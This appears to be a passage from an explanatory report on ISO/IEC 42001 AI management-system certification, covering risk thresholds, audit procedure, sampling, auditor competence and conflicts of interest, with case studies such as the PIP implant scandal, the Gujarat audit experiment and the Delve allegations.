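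An auditor could also question the size of the test. If the lenient firm had run only 100 cases and found 3 harmful answers, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 0.6% to 8.5%, so the firm couldn't be confident that it was under its own 5% limit. With 30 harmful answers in 1,000 cases, the interval narrows to about 2% to 4.3%. The auditor could raise this under Clause 9.1, which requires methods that produce valid results, but no clause sets a sample size.

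The percentage also doesn't show how severe the harmful answers are. Thirty wrong answers about mixing medicines could kill someone, whereas the same number about a returns policy would be a nuisance. The firm has to assess consequences as well as likelihood, so an auditor can object if it counted the errors without examining them. Auditors decide how far to pursue any of this, but they can't fail the firm simply for choosing 5%, because the standard doesn't require a lower figure.

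### The case for leaving the numbers out

Defenders of the standard can reasonably argue that no single error limit would suit most of its users. ISO presents it as suitable for organisations of any size in all industries, so the same text has to serve a hospital, a bank and a two-person firm. A 1% limit on errors would be dangerously lenient for software that calculates drug doses but unnecessary for software that recommends films. The bank's fraud detector can miss a fraud or freeze an honest customer's card, and reducing one kind of mistake often increases the other.

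A fixed error rate would also mean little without a fixed test, because the same chatbot can meet a 1% limit on easy questions and fail a 5% limit on hard ones. ISO would have to prescribe the questions as well as the limit for every use of AI, and the two-person firm might have to pay for tests designed for a hospital.

The numbers would also go out of date. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI agents, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) estimate that ISO/IEC 42001 is likely to be revised about every five years, while AI capabilities shift significantly every few months. They say the ISO approach gives up depth, detail and robust guarantees for outsiders in exchange for flexibility, broad applicability and a text that doesn't need frequent revision.

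I find this convincing as an argument against one universal threshold, but it doesn't justify everything that the standard leaves open.

ISO could have required organisations to disclose their risk criteria to customers, or to explain why a limit is good enough for the people it affects, without setting the limit itself. The present text gives the lenient firm's customers no right to learn that its limit is 5%. Comparing the limit with existing non-AI practice would provide a reference point outside the firm, but that comparison appears only in guidance. Flexibility also makes the certificate harder to interpret. Yin and Schmeidler, writing about the environmental standard ISO 14001, discuss the possibility that organisations implement standardised management systems very differently even when the systems look similar from outside.

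### Where thresholds could come from

Annex D of the standard describes integration with generic or sector-specific management-system standards as "essential" for responsible development and use. It cites ISO 13485 and IEC 62304 for medical devices, and ISO 22000 for food. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications built on language models, likewise concludes that a common framework still needs calibration for each sector.

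These companion standards fill only part of the gap. ISO 13485 and ISO 22000 are also management-system standards, and IEC 62304 deals with software life cycle processes. A hospital supplier that follows them will have more specific duties, but none of them sets a maximum rate of harmful answers for a chatbot. Technical standards help with measurement. ISO/IEC TS 4213, which the guidance cites for the F1 score, covers how to assess classification performance. Two firms that use it can at least measure the same thing in the same way, but they still have to decide what score is good enough.

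*CEDAR-42001* cites two security standards for industrial control systems, IEC 62443 and NIST SP 800-82, that go further by relating security expectations to how critical a system is and what could happen if it failed. An AI standard for a single sector could do the same with error rates, setting a stricter limit for a chatbot that discusses medicines than for one that discusses parcels.

AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents, already sets performance thresholds. According to Trout and colleagues, certification depends on meeting benchmarks in standardised quarterly evaluations. They compare the difference to that between asking whether a car has brakes and asking whether it stops within a given distance. Trout and two co-authors work for the company that maintains AIUC-1, which their report discloses, and they acknowledge that their standard is more rigid and burdensome and that its requirements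 tend to change. It is also much narrower than ISO/IEC 42001, so it wouldn't help the bank with an older fraud detector that doesn't use a language model.

An outside threshold binds a firm only if the firm has a reason to adopt it. A buyer can provide that reason by writing a limit into the contract, along with the test the vendor must use. The vendor would then find it difficult to defend a looser internal criterion in an audit. However, the audit alone is not a reliable safeguard for the buyer, because clause 4.2 lets the vendor determine which of its interested parties' requirements the management system will address. A right to see the test results, and to end the contract if they are too poor, would protect the buyer whatever the vendor decides.

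## What auditors examine and where their judgement decides

An organisation that seeks certification sets most of its own limits, and auditors then decide whether it keeps to them. ISO/IEC 42006, dated 7 July 2025 (IEC, 2025), adds requirements for AI to the general rules of ISO/IEC 17021-1. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation body, reproduces most clauses of both standards. The standards set the order of an audit and many of its formalities, but two competent audit teams following them can still disagree at every step.

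### Application and scope

The certification body first reviews the application to check that it has the competence for the job and that the proposed scope makes sense. Under ISO/IEC 42006, it must ensure that the scope includes "all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system" and that the client's risk assessment covers services that cross the scope's boundary, such as a database shared with another division.

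This restricts the freedom that clause 4.3 of ISO/IEC 42001 gives the organisation, but auditors can differ over what is "significant". Suppose the maker of the applicant-screening tool wants to certify the team that trains the model but not the team that adapts it for each employer. One auditor may treat the adaptation as a separate service and ask only for a description of the interface. Another may refuse the scope on the grounds that an employer's settings can bring back a bias that the training team removed.

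Before the audit, the certification body has to ask the client whether any relevant information, such as source code or raw data, is too sensitive for the auditors to see. It then decides whether it can audit adequately without that information. If it can't, the audit has to wait until the client arranges access. The clause doesn't list what auditors must see, so one certification body might accept a summary of the training data where another would insist on seeing the data itself.

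### How long the audit takes

ISO/IEC 42006 has a compulsory annex on audit time. Sensiba's *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits*, from a firm that does such audits, gives figures that it attributes to the standard. They depend on the organisation's role and on how many people do work that affects its AI management system. Someone who spends half their time on AI counts as half a person. These are some of the figures, in auditor days, with the AI headcount across the top:

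| Role | 1–10 | 11–15 | 16–25 | 26–45 | 126–175 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Producer | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8.5 | 13 |
| Developer, provider or user | 3.5 | 4 | 4.5 | 6 | 9 |
| Multiple roles | 6.5 | 8 | 9.5 | 11.5 | 17.5 |

Say the screening company has 12 people who work on AI full time and eight in IT and legal who spend half their time on it:

headcount = 12 + (8 × 0.5) = 16

It would get 7 audit days as a producer, which Sensiba defines as an organisation responsible for the full life cycle of an AI product. If the certification body decides that four of the eight support staff have no real effect on the management system, the headcount falls to 14 and the audit to 6 days.

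The choice of role makes a bigger difference. With a headcount of 16, the company would get 4.5 days as a developer and 9.5 as an organisation with multiple roles. Sensiba adds that a company with several roles can use the higher-value one for its estimate, which would reduce the 9.5 days to 7. The total also includes time for writing the report and discussions within the audit team, so the auditors spend less time than this examining the company.

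Headcount is a crude measure of how much there is to examine, since ten people can build a system that screens millions of applicants. ISO/IEC 17021-1 therefore also requires the certification body to consider complexity and risk. A draft of the annex from ISO/IEC (2025) has headings for factors that adjust audit time and for deviations from the baseline, and both also call for judgement.

The two standards also treat technical experts' time differently. ISO/IEC 17021-1 doesn't count it towards the length of the audit, but ISO/IEC 42006 describes its figures as covering the audit team and any technical experts on site. Certification bodies have disagreed over this kind of detail before. European Accreditation's *ISO 27001 ISMS calculation of audit time* (2018) addresses a query about a certification body that calculated "effective personnel" before looking up the audit time for an information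 security client, although the relevant standard had no such term.

### Stage 1: the documents

In stage 1, auditors examine the design of the management system on paper, including the AI policy, the risk assessment and the Statement of Applicability. The *ISO 42001 Client Information Note* from LRQA, a certification body, describes a first visit that usually lasts two days and includes a review with top management. ISO/IEC 42006 requires a written report on stage 1, which the certification body must review before proceeding to stage 2.

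The auditors have to decide whether the client is ready and which weaknesses to flag as possible nonconformities. They also begin to assess the controls. One audit objective in ISO/IEC 42006 is to ensure that the client has identified the necessary controls from its risk assessment, so auditors have to do more than check that the Statement of Applicability is complete.

Suppose the screening company has excluded the control on event logs because employers keep their own records of who applied. One auditor may accept that justification, while another may object that those records don't show how the tool scored applicants, so the company couldn't investigate a complaint. ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't settle which auditor is right.

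### Stage 2: interviews and samples

An explicit objective of stage 2 under ISO/IEC 42006 is to confirm that the client "adheres to its own policies, objectives and procedures". An auditor might pick one release of the screening tool and ask for the test plan, the results and the approval. They might then ask an engineer what happens when a release fails its test, and watch a human reviewer handle a few rejected applications.

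They can't look at everything, and a small sample misses a lot. If 5% of the company's release records are faulty, each record drawn at random has a 95% chance of being sound. The chance that 20 records are all sound is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

so an auditor who checks 20 records will find nothing wrong about 36% of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one fault, the auditor needs a sample of size n for which 0.95ⁿ is no more than 0.05. That means dividing the logarithm of 0.05 by the logarithm of 0.95, which gives 58.4, or 59 records. Rarer faults are much harder to catch. If 1% of the records are faulty, a sample of 20 misses them all about 82% of the time, and the auditor needs 299.

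These figures assume random samples from a large set of records, but auditors' samples are usually not random. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires only "appropriate sampling" and gives no sample size. Auditors have a few days to cover every clause, so they tend to follow a trail from one record to the next, or pick whatever looks recent or risky. The client knows the dates in advance and normally provides a guide to accompany each auditor. Guides must not interfere, but they can still influence what the auditor sees, if only because they know which records are easy to find.

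A sample chosen by judgement can do better than a random one. Suppose the company has 1,000 release records, 50 of them faulty, and 40 of the faulty ones are among the 100 releases rushed to meet a deadline. An auditor who suspects this and picks five of the rushed releases has about a 92% chance of finding a fault (1 − 0.6⁵). An auditor who accepts five tidy examples from the guide may have no chance. Either way, nobody can use the formula above to calculate how much confidence the result deserves. The 2018 edition of ISO 19011, ISO's guidance on auditing management systems, acknowledges this drawback of judgement-based sampling.

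### Why auditors don't test the model

The list of audit methods in ISO/IEC 17021-1 is open-ended, so an auditor could ask the screening company to run its bias test while they watch. However, neither standard's clauses on conducting audits require auditors to test the model themselves, for example by submitting invented applications to see whom the tool rejects, and they don't normally do so. They check that the company ran its test, the method was valid, the right person approved the result and somebody acted on any failure.

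This division of labour is sensible because the company can test every version it releases, while an auditor who tested the tool would learn about one version on one day. If the company's testing process is good, checking it gives assurance about more versions.

A company can keep good records of a bad test. If the company's test data contains only three applicants with career gaps, the tool may pass a bias test that could not have revealed bias against such applicants. An auditor can object that the method isn't valid, but only if they know enough about machine learning to ask what was in the test data.

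### Grading what they find

Auditors have to classify each nonconformity. ISO/IEC 17021-1 defines a major nonconformity as one that affects the management system's capability to achieve its intended results. Only a major nonconformity delays the client's certificate until the certification body has verified the correction.

If 19 of the 20 release records in a sample are in order and one has no approval, an auditor could call the missing approval a slip and grade it minor. Another might grade it major because the release was the biggest of the year, or because the company's internal audit had missed the problem. Even a random sample of this size wouldn't show which grade is right. The 95% confidence interval for the true share of faulty records would run from about 0.1% to 25%, which is consistent with either an isolated mistake or a process that often fails.

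An auditor can also record an "opportunity for improvement". The rules forbid using this label for a nonconformity, but an auditor who isn't sure the company has broken a requirement may use it, and the company then doesn't have to submit a correction. If the company disputes a finding, the lead auditor tries to resolve the disagreement and refers any unresolved points to the certification body.

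### The certification decision

Someone who took no part in the audit decides whether to certify the client, based mainly on the audit report, the team's recommendation and the client's response to any nonconformities. This reviewer can ask the auditors for more information, so a cautious one may hold up a certificate that another would grant. But the reviewer sees only what the team chose to write down, and the report is unlikely to mention the applicants with career gaps if the auditors never asked about them.

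ISO/IEC 42006 requires the people who review audit reports to meet much the same competence criteria as the auditors. It allows the person who makes the final decision to have more general knowledge if a different employee reviews the report. After a surveillance audit, the certification body can maintain a certificate without a separate review, based only on the lead auditor's positive conclusion, unless the audit found a major nonconformity or another possible reason for suspension.

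### Who is qualified to judge

ISO/IEC 17021-1 mostly leaves certification bodies to set their own criteria for competence. ISO/IEC 42006 sets minimums. Every auditor needs:

- education or training equivalent to university level
- at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year related to AI systems
- at least 24 hours of training that covers AI management system audits
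- experience of at least ten audit days or three management-system audits, gained in the past five years.

The audit team as a whole must also know about machine-learning methods, bias, data quality and all the controls in Annex A. It must be able to trace signs of an incident that seriously harmed people back to the part of the management system that failed.

These requirements don't guarantee that anyone on the team has built or tested a model. The clause doesn't specify what work counts as "related to AI systems", so one certification body might accept a year spent buying AI software and another might not. The certification body must also match the team to the client's technical area, which it can define by type of AI, such as image recognition, or by use, such as fraud detection.

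A certification body can use technical experts to fill gaps in an audit team's knowledge. An expert advises the team but can't act as an auditor, and has to be directed and accompanied by one. An expert could tell the lead auditor that the screening company's bias test is worthless, but the auditors would decide whether to make that a finding. The auditors also have to realise that they need an expert, which is harder if they know little about the subject. Individual experts can come from outside, but ISO/IEC 42006 doesn't allow the certification body to outsource the audit to another organisation.

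ISO/IEC 42006 appears to allow for a shortage of experienced auditors. A lead auditor should have trained under someone who has conducted at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Until the end of 2027, two years after the year of publication, experience of three information security audits can substitute for experience with ISO/IEC 42001. A lead auditor in 2026 may therefore know information security well but have little practice in judging AI risk. BSI says the competence criteria are so specific because this is "a new certification market". The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) also lists skills among the obstacles to a reliable market in AI assurance, which includes certification.

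### How consistent auditors are

Nobody appears to have published a test in which two teams audit the same AI management system, so the closest evidence comes from other fields. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) examined nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at suppliers' factories. Audit teams reported fewer violations when they had less experience or training, and when one of the auditors had been to the factory before. The researchers did not send two teams to the same factory, so differences between the factories may explain part of the gap. Still, factory audits deal with fairly concrete things like fire exits and working hours, and there is no obvious reason why auditors would agree more closely about whether a company has the right controls for an AI system.

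ISO/IEC 42006 may reduce the differences between certification bodies, and ISO (2025) presents it as ensuring that they have the necessary competence and rigour. But its stated aim has become more modest. According to AI Standards Hub, the 2023 draft was meant to ensure the "comparability and reproducibility of certificates", whereas ISO/IEC (2025) describes the requirements in the published text as ones that "support the demonstration of competence, consistency and reliability". A buyer shouldn't assume that another certification body would have made the same decision.

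### Certificates that came before the rules

Some well-known certificates are older than ISO/IEC 42006. AWS was certified in 2024, and Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, announced its certificate in January 2025, six months before the standard came out. Their auditors still had to follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, and drafts of ISO/IEC 42006 were already circulating, but there was no published minimum for an auditor's AI experience or the length of an audit.

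The early audits may still have been sound, since a certification body could have used stricter criteria of its own. A buyer has to ask what those criteria were, whereas for a newer certificate the buyer can start from the published rules. Accreditation bodies have begun to enforce these rules. Under criteria dated January 2026, NABCB (2026) assesses a certification body's competence against ISO/IEC 42006. An older certificate can also come under the new rules at its next surveillance or recertification audit, so the date of the latest audit is more informative than the date of the original announcement.

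### What a certificate formally attests

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate means that the auditors found, from the evidence they sampled, that the organisation's AI management system conforms to the standard within the stated scope. Beyond the usual wording, ISO/IEC 42006 requires the certificate to identify the version of the Statement of Applicability it is based on and to state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services.

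*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* claims that the standard for certification bodies explicitly says a certificate doesn't attest that any system is safe. The conclusion is right, but the claim overstates the text, because no clause in NABCB's checklist states this. The closest is the labelling clause, which covers how the certificate may be used. ISO/IEC 17021-1 also supports the conclusion, because it forbids clients to suggest that the certification body has certified a product.

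A company that wants a certification mark for the AI product itself needs a separate scheme. The ISO/IEC introduction refers to ISO/IEC 17065, which covers the certification of products, processes and services. According to the introduction, such a scheme can use an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to avoid repeating tests. The screening company could therefore show its certificate in a sales presentation, provided it stated the scope correctly, but it couldn't label the tool "ISO/IEC 42001 certified".

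### The PIP breast implants

In the best-known case of an audit missing a dangerous product, the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. French inspectors discovered this in 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women around the world had received PIP implants. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, admitted telling staff to hide the truth from the auditors, and a French court later sent him to prison for fraud.

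The auditors came from TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company that served as PIP's "notified body", an organisation that EU governments authorise to assess products before they go on sale. TÜV Rheinland assessed PIP's quality system and visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice. In that time it never examined PIP's business records or had the implants tested. The purchase records could have shown that PIP was buying too little approved gel for the number of implants it sold.

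Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. The German courts asked the EU Court of Justice what medical device law required of a notified body. In *Schmitt* (C-219/15, 2017), the Court ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to take all the steps necessary to meet their obligations if there was evidence that a device might not comply. The Court also held that notified bodies exist to protect patients, but left it to national law to decide when a patient can claim damages. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim later that year, while a Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. TÜV Rheinland has maintained that PIP deceived it too.

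The comparison with ISO/IEC 42001 holds for the auditors' dependence on the client. ISO/IEC 42001 auditors also work mainly from the client's records, on dates agreed in advance, and the client pays them. A company could deceive them in much the same way by keeping one set of test results for the auditors and another for its engineers. The people harmed, such as rejected applicants, would not be parties to the contract, just as the patients were not.

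The comparison with the implant case fails in two respects. TÜV Rheinland had a legal role in letting the implants onto the market, so patients could reasonably think that somebody had checked the product. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't cover the product or permit its sale. The implants also had an approved filling, so one laboratory test could have exposed the fraud. The screening tool has no agreed specification to test against, and the more likely problem is that an honest company used a poor test, which an unannounced audit wouldn't reveal.

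Unannounced visits would still make it harder to deceive auditors. EU law on medical devices now requires notified bodies to make one at least every five years and to test a sample of the products. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, certification bodies can choose to conduct short-notice or unannounced audits to investigate complaints, respond to changes or follow up a suspension, so a certified company that attracts no complaints may never have one.

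## Who pays the auditor and who checks the audit

### The client pays

An organisation that wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gets quotes from certification bodies, then chooses one and pays it. If it finds the auditors too strict, it can hire a different body next time. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the same arrangement in markets from financial accounting to certification under the environmental standard ISO 14001. Because the audited firm chooses the auditor, pays the fee and receives the report, the auditor has a reason to shade the truth to keep the business. ISO/IEC 17021-1 lists the client's payment as a potential threat to impartiality.

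Being paid by the client can influence an auditor even without a bribe. An auditor who finds that a version of the applicant-screening tool was released without approval can often justify calling this either a minor or a major nonconformity. Calling it minor keeps the client happy, and an outsider would struggle to prove that judgment wrong.

Certification bodies have a reason to resist this pressure, because a certificate is worth little if buyers think anyone can get one. But that only helps if buyers can tell a strict certification body from a lenient one, and they rarely see enough of an audit to judge. The accreditors' transfer rules also make it harder to shop around for a lenient one. A certification body that takes over an accredited certificate has to review the latest audit reports and any open nonconformities, and it can't take over a suspended certificate. But the client can still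 apply to the new body for an initial audit.

### What the safeguards can catch

ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires a certification body to identify threats to its impartiality, such as ownership links with a client, and to remove or reduce them. The certification body may not advise a client on building the management system it certifies. An auditor who has worked as the client's consultant must normally wait at least two years before auditing that client. These rules work well against relationships that appear in a contract or on a CV, but the client still pays the certification body.

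A certification body also may not market its audits as linked with a consultancy's services, and it must act if a consultancy claims that using a particular certification body will make certification easier, faster or cheaper. A buyer may notice such a claim in an advertisement, but an unwritten understanding between the two companies is much harder to find.

Accreditation bodies provide an outside check on certification bodies. They can read a certification body's files and find auditors who lack the required experience, audits that were too short, or reports that repeat the same text for different clients. They are less likely to notice a question that the auditors should have asked but didn't, because the files contain no record of it.

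In a witnessed audit, an assessor from the accreditation body watches the auditors at work and may notice, for example, that an auditor doesn't understand the client's test data. However, the auditors know that someone is watching, and the assessor sees only a few of the certification body's audits. Certification bodies also pay their accreditors, which creates a milder form of the same conflict of interest. The conflict is milder because a certification body usually has few accreditors to choose from.

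Complaints can reveal problems that the auditors' sample missed, since employees and customers see the company all year. Anyone can complain to the certification body about a certified client, or to the accreditor about the certification body. But a rejected job applicant is unlikely to know who certified the maker of the tool that screened them.

None of these safeguards requires a second team to repeat an audit and compare the results. Researchers in India did something close to that for pollution audits.

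### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat introduced yearly environmental audits for plants with high pollution potential. Each plant hired and paid a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator. The scheme's written rules were strict. Auditors needed relevant degrees and a new licence every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports.

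The regulator, the auditors and the plants all told Duflo and colleagues that the audits were unreliable. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000. Some auditors were apparently not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a reformed system and left the other 240 under the old one. The reform had four parts:

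- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the cost of measuring pollution and leave a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the readings, chosen at random. Auditors knew that these "back-checks" could happen, but the visits were unannounced.
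- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

To see how the old system performed, the researchers also back-checked some of the plants that remained under it. For particulate matter, an air pollutant, auditors reported that only 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit, while the back-checks found that 59% did. The auditors reported readings between 75% and 100% of the limit for 73% of the plants, but only 19% of the back-check readings were in that range.

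Across all pollutants, the rate of false compliance is the gap between what auditors reported and what the back-checks found:

false compliance = share of audit readings within the limit − share of back-check readings within the limit

Under the old system, the difference was 28.8 percentage points (84.5% − 55.7%). The reform reduced it by 23.4 points, to about 5.4, a fall of 81%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly at the plants in the reformed group, so better auditors joining the reform can't explain the improvement.

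Plants in the reformed group also polluted less than those in the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cut their water pollution. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and it falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the most extreme readings. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues suggest that the dirtiest plants had the most to gain from cleaning up because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them.

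The experiment can't show which part of the reform had the largest effect, because the reformed plants got the whole package. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy in the second year, which is some evidence that this pay helped, but that comparison was not randomised.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 certification lacks

| Feature | Gujarat reform | ISO/IEC 42001 certification |
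|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | Random assignment | The client chooses |
| Payment | Flat fee from a central fund | The client pays an agreed fee |
| Repeat checks | Independent engineers repeated 20% of readings | No routine repeat audit |
| Reward for accuracy | More accurate auditors earned more | No rule links pay to accuracy |

The safeguards around ISO/IEC 42001 have more in common with Gujarat's old audit system, which also relied on qualifications, periodic approval and the threat of losing that approval. Gujarat was stricter in requiring clients to change auditors after a number of years, which ISO/IEC 17021-1 does not. The ISO safeguards are stronger on audit time, because ISO/IEC 42006 sets compulsory rules that make it harder for certification bodies to win clients by charging too little to do the work.

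The experiment by Duflo and colleagues shows that qualified auditors can produce misleading reports on a large scale when clients choose and pay them, and that the same audit firms can report more accurately under different incentives. They warn that their results may not apply to other sectors or countries, and nobody has run a similar test on AI management systems, so the 29% figure is not an estimate of how many ISO/IEC 42001 audits are false.

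Back-checks would probably be the easiest part of the reform to copy. An accreditation body could send a second team to one client in five, soon after the first audit, to examine the same release records and test plans. If the original audit took seven auditor days and the second team repeated all of it, back-checks would add an average of 0.2 × 7 = 1.4 auditor days per audit. Risk assessments leave more room for honest disagreement than measurements of chimney dust, so a single difference between the teams would prove little. A certification body whose auditors regularly found fewer problems than the second team would be easier to identify.

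Random assignment of auditors would be harder to introduce. In Gujarat, the law required the audits, and a plant that failed to submit one risked closure. Under a voluntary standard, a company that dislikes its assigned auditor can go without a certificate or buy an unaccredited one. Large customers could change that by accepting only certificates from a scheme that assigns auditors.

### Who audits the factories

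Short and colleagues analysed factory audits at almost 6,000 suppliers in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid them than when the buyer did. Inexperienced teams and returning auditors also reported fewer violations. Part of the payment difference may come from the factories, since suppliers willing to pay for an audit might have fewer violations.

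All-male audit teams also reported fewer violations. *Monitoring the Monitors* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2014), which summarises an earlier version of the research, draws on studies of "street-level" officials who, much like auditors, have to use their own judgement when they apply rules.

The finding about repeat visits poses a problem for a three-year certification cycle. Auditors who return to the screening company each year know its systems and may spot changes that a newcomer would miss. They may also have become friendly with the staff, or be reluctant to criticise something they accepted the year before. A certification body can deal with this by changing some of the team while keeping one person who knows the client.

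An employer considering the screening tool could commission and pay for its own audit of the vendor. The auditor would then have a reason to please the employer, which wants to know about problems before signing a contract. This would protect the employer better than it protects the applicants, whose interests may differ.

### The Ali Enterprises fire

On 11 September 2012, a fire at Ali Enterprises, a garment factory in Karachi, Pakistan, killed more than 250 workers. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Inspectors Certified Pakistani Factory as Safe Before Disaster [Pakistan]* describes barred windows and a single open exit. According to Zaheer (2012), in *Italy-based firm under fire for Karachi factory disaster*, the Italian certification company RINA had certified the factory three weeks before the fire under SA8000, a standard for working conditions that includes health and safety.

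The factory's main customer was KiK, a German discount retailer. Pakistan Today's *Inspectors certified factory as safe before disaster* reports that Social Accountability International, the American non-profit behind SA8000, relied on affiliates such as RINA to carry out the inspections and got much of its funding from corporations. SAAS, an accreditation body, was responsible for checking RINA.

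KiK's *Factory Fire in Karachi [Pakistan]* (2014) says that a third party had audited the factory four times, most recently in December 2011, until no fire safety findings remained. KiK says it then placed its orders in good faith. RINA maintains that the factory met the standard when it was audited, about two months before the fire, and that photographs taken afterwards show substantially different conditions. Social Accountability International suspended RINA's work for it in Pakistan. RINA also reviewed the case with SAAS, which then revised the standard, particularly on fire safety.

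The cause of the fire was disputed for years. Dawn's *Baldia factory fire, 2012* quotes a local business leader who blamed sabotage and a labour campaigner who pointed to sealed exits and chemicals in the basement. A Pakistani court convicted two men of arson in 2020. Even in a fire started by arson, workers needed a way out of the building.

By RINA's account, the factory became dangerous within weeks of a satisfactory audit, and buyers got no warning from the certificate. RINA's critics say the inspectors missed or ignored hazards that were already there. On either account, at least five outside audits had failed to keep the exits open. Campaigners quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Pakistan* argue that the certificate made matters worse because it left the owners and KiK with no incentive to improve safety.

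A company that uses AI to screen job applicants could replace its model the week after an audit, and employers would still see the same certificate. The company would have to follow its own procedures for the change, but the auditors might not check whether it had done so until the following year.

### Allegations of ready-made audits

In March 2026 an anonymous writer accused Delve, an American start-up that sells compliance software, of helping its customers obtain sham audits. The writer, DeepDelver (2026), claims in *Delve* to work for one of those customers, and alleges that Delve supplied made-up evidence of board meetings and security tests and wrote the auditors' conclusions before any independent review, and that audit firms then approved the reports without real checks. The allegations centre on SOC 2, an American type of report on a company's security controls, but also cover ISO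 27001.

The allegations rest partly on a spreadsheet of confidential files that became public. The spreadsheet linked to 494 SOC 2 reports and 81 ISO 27001 certificates, according to Sulat's *The $300 million compliance factory that certified nothing*. DeepDelver also describes haggling Delve down from $15,000 to $6,000 for a package with SOC 2, ISO 27001 and 200 hours of security testing. If the whole fee went to the testing, it would cover only $30 an hour and leave nothing for the audits. The price is reminiscent of the cheap audits in Gujarat, but it doesn't prove fraud, since start-ups often sell at a loss to attract customers.

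Delve denies the accusations. Its *Response to Misleading Claims* states that the company issues no audit reports, that independent auditors test the controls and write the final reports, and that its templates are only starting points. Customers can choose their own auditor or one from Delve's network. Kaushik, Delve's chief executive, later apologised in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks* for the company's falling short of its own standards as it grew. He announced free repeat audits and the removal of some audit firms from the network. He also blamed the posts on a cyberattack and a smear campaign that he said used fabricated claims.

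Accorp, one of the audit firms DeepDelver names, has denied any affiliation with Delve, according to Development Corporate. Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). Analytics Drift reports that no regulator had taken formal action by 4 April.

Scape, a Delve customer, insists in *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026) that its security controls exist and work independently of Delve, and that the open question is whether anyone verified them. The controls may well work as Scape says, but its customers can't tell from the certificate. IANS warns in *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) that companies that relied on flawed certificates may be the ones that face legal liability.

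The allegations matter for ISO/IEC 42001 because the same kind of company is moving into AI certification. Sacra's *$300M/year SOC 2 for AI*, an investor research report, forecasts that the standard will be the next big market for Vanta, another compliance software firm. Such software can legitimately save a lot of work, for example by collecting test records automatically. But if a company simply accepts a policy or risk assessment written for every customer, an auditor can learn little about that company from it.

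A public regulator has stronger powers than an accreditation body to act on false audits. In 2024 the SEC, which regulates American financial markets, barred the accounting firm BF Borgers from auditing the accounts that companies file with it, over fraudulent audit reports (SEC, 2024). An accreditation body can withdraw its recognition of a certification body, but the certification body can still issue unaccredited certificates.

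### What outsiders can see

A buyer can usually find out whether a certificate exists and what it covers. Many companies publish theirs, and under ISO/IEC 17021-1 a certification body has to confirm a certificate's status and scope to anyone who asks, except in special cases such as a security risk. The audit report normally stays between the certification body and the client, so the buyer doesn't know how many nonconformities the auditors found, which records they examined or whether they asked about the test data.

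The Statement of Applicability is often confidential too, so an employer might learn that the screening company's certificate covers "development of recruitment software" but not that the company excluded the control on event logs.

The standards themselves cost money. ISO/IEC offer a free preview of the final draft of ISO/IEC 42006, including the table of contents, but sell the rest. A rejected applicant who wanted to know what the auditors should have checked would also need ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 17021-1. The free Indian versions help, but few applicants would think to look for them.

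### Confidentiality and disclosure

There are good reasons to keep parts of an audit report private. The report can describe unreleased products or unfixed weaknesses, which would be useful to competitors or attackers. Staff may also speak more freely if they don't expect their answers to be published. If every nonconformity became public, clients would have more reason to hide problems and press auditors for softer findings, which would worsen the conflict of interest that comes from clients paying their auditors.

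These arguments are weaker for a summary of the audit. A certification body could publish the audit's dates, the number of auditor days, the methods and the parts of the business examined without revealing any code. The Forest Stewardship Council, which runs a timber certification scheme, already requires public summaries of forest audits. Accreditation bodies could also publish what they found when they observed a certification body's auditors.

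EPIC (2026), an American privacy group, asked California's regulator to make auditors of data brokers (companies that trade in personal information) verify the brokers' conclusions independently, and to require detailed explanations of the compliance process. Such explanations would help the screening company's customers more than a count of nonconformities, because a count of zero could mean either that the company was careful or that its auditors were lenient. A description of the work would show whether anyone had looked at how the tool treats applicants with career gaps.

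## What older management-system standards have achieved

Certification could make AI safer even if the audits are weak, because companies may change how they work while preparing for them. One way to test this is to compare how often things go wrong at certified companies and at similar uncertified ones. Nobody appears to have done this for ISO/IEC 42001, so the best available evidence comes from older standards for quality, pollution and workplace safety.

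### Outcome studies of ISO/IEC 42001

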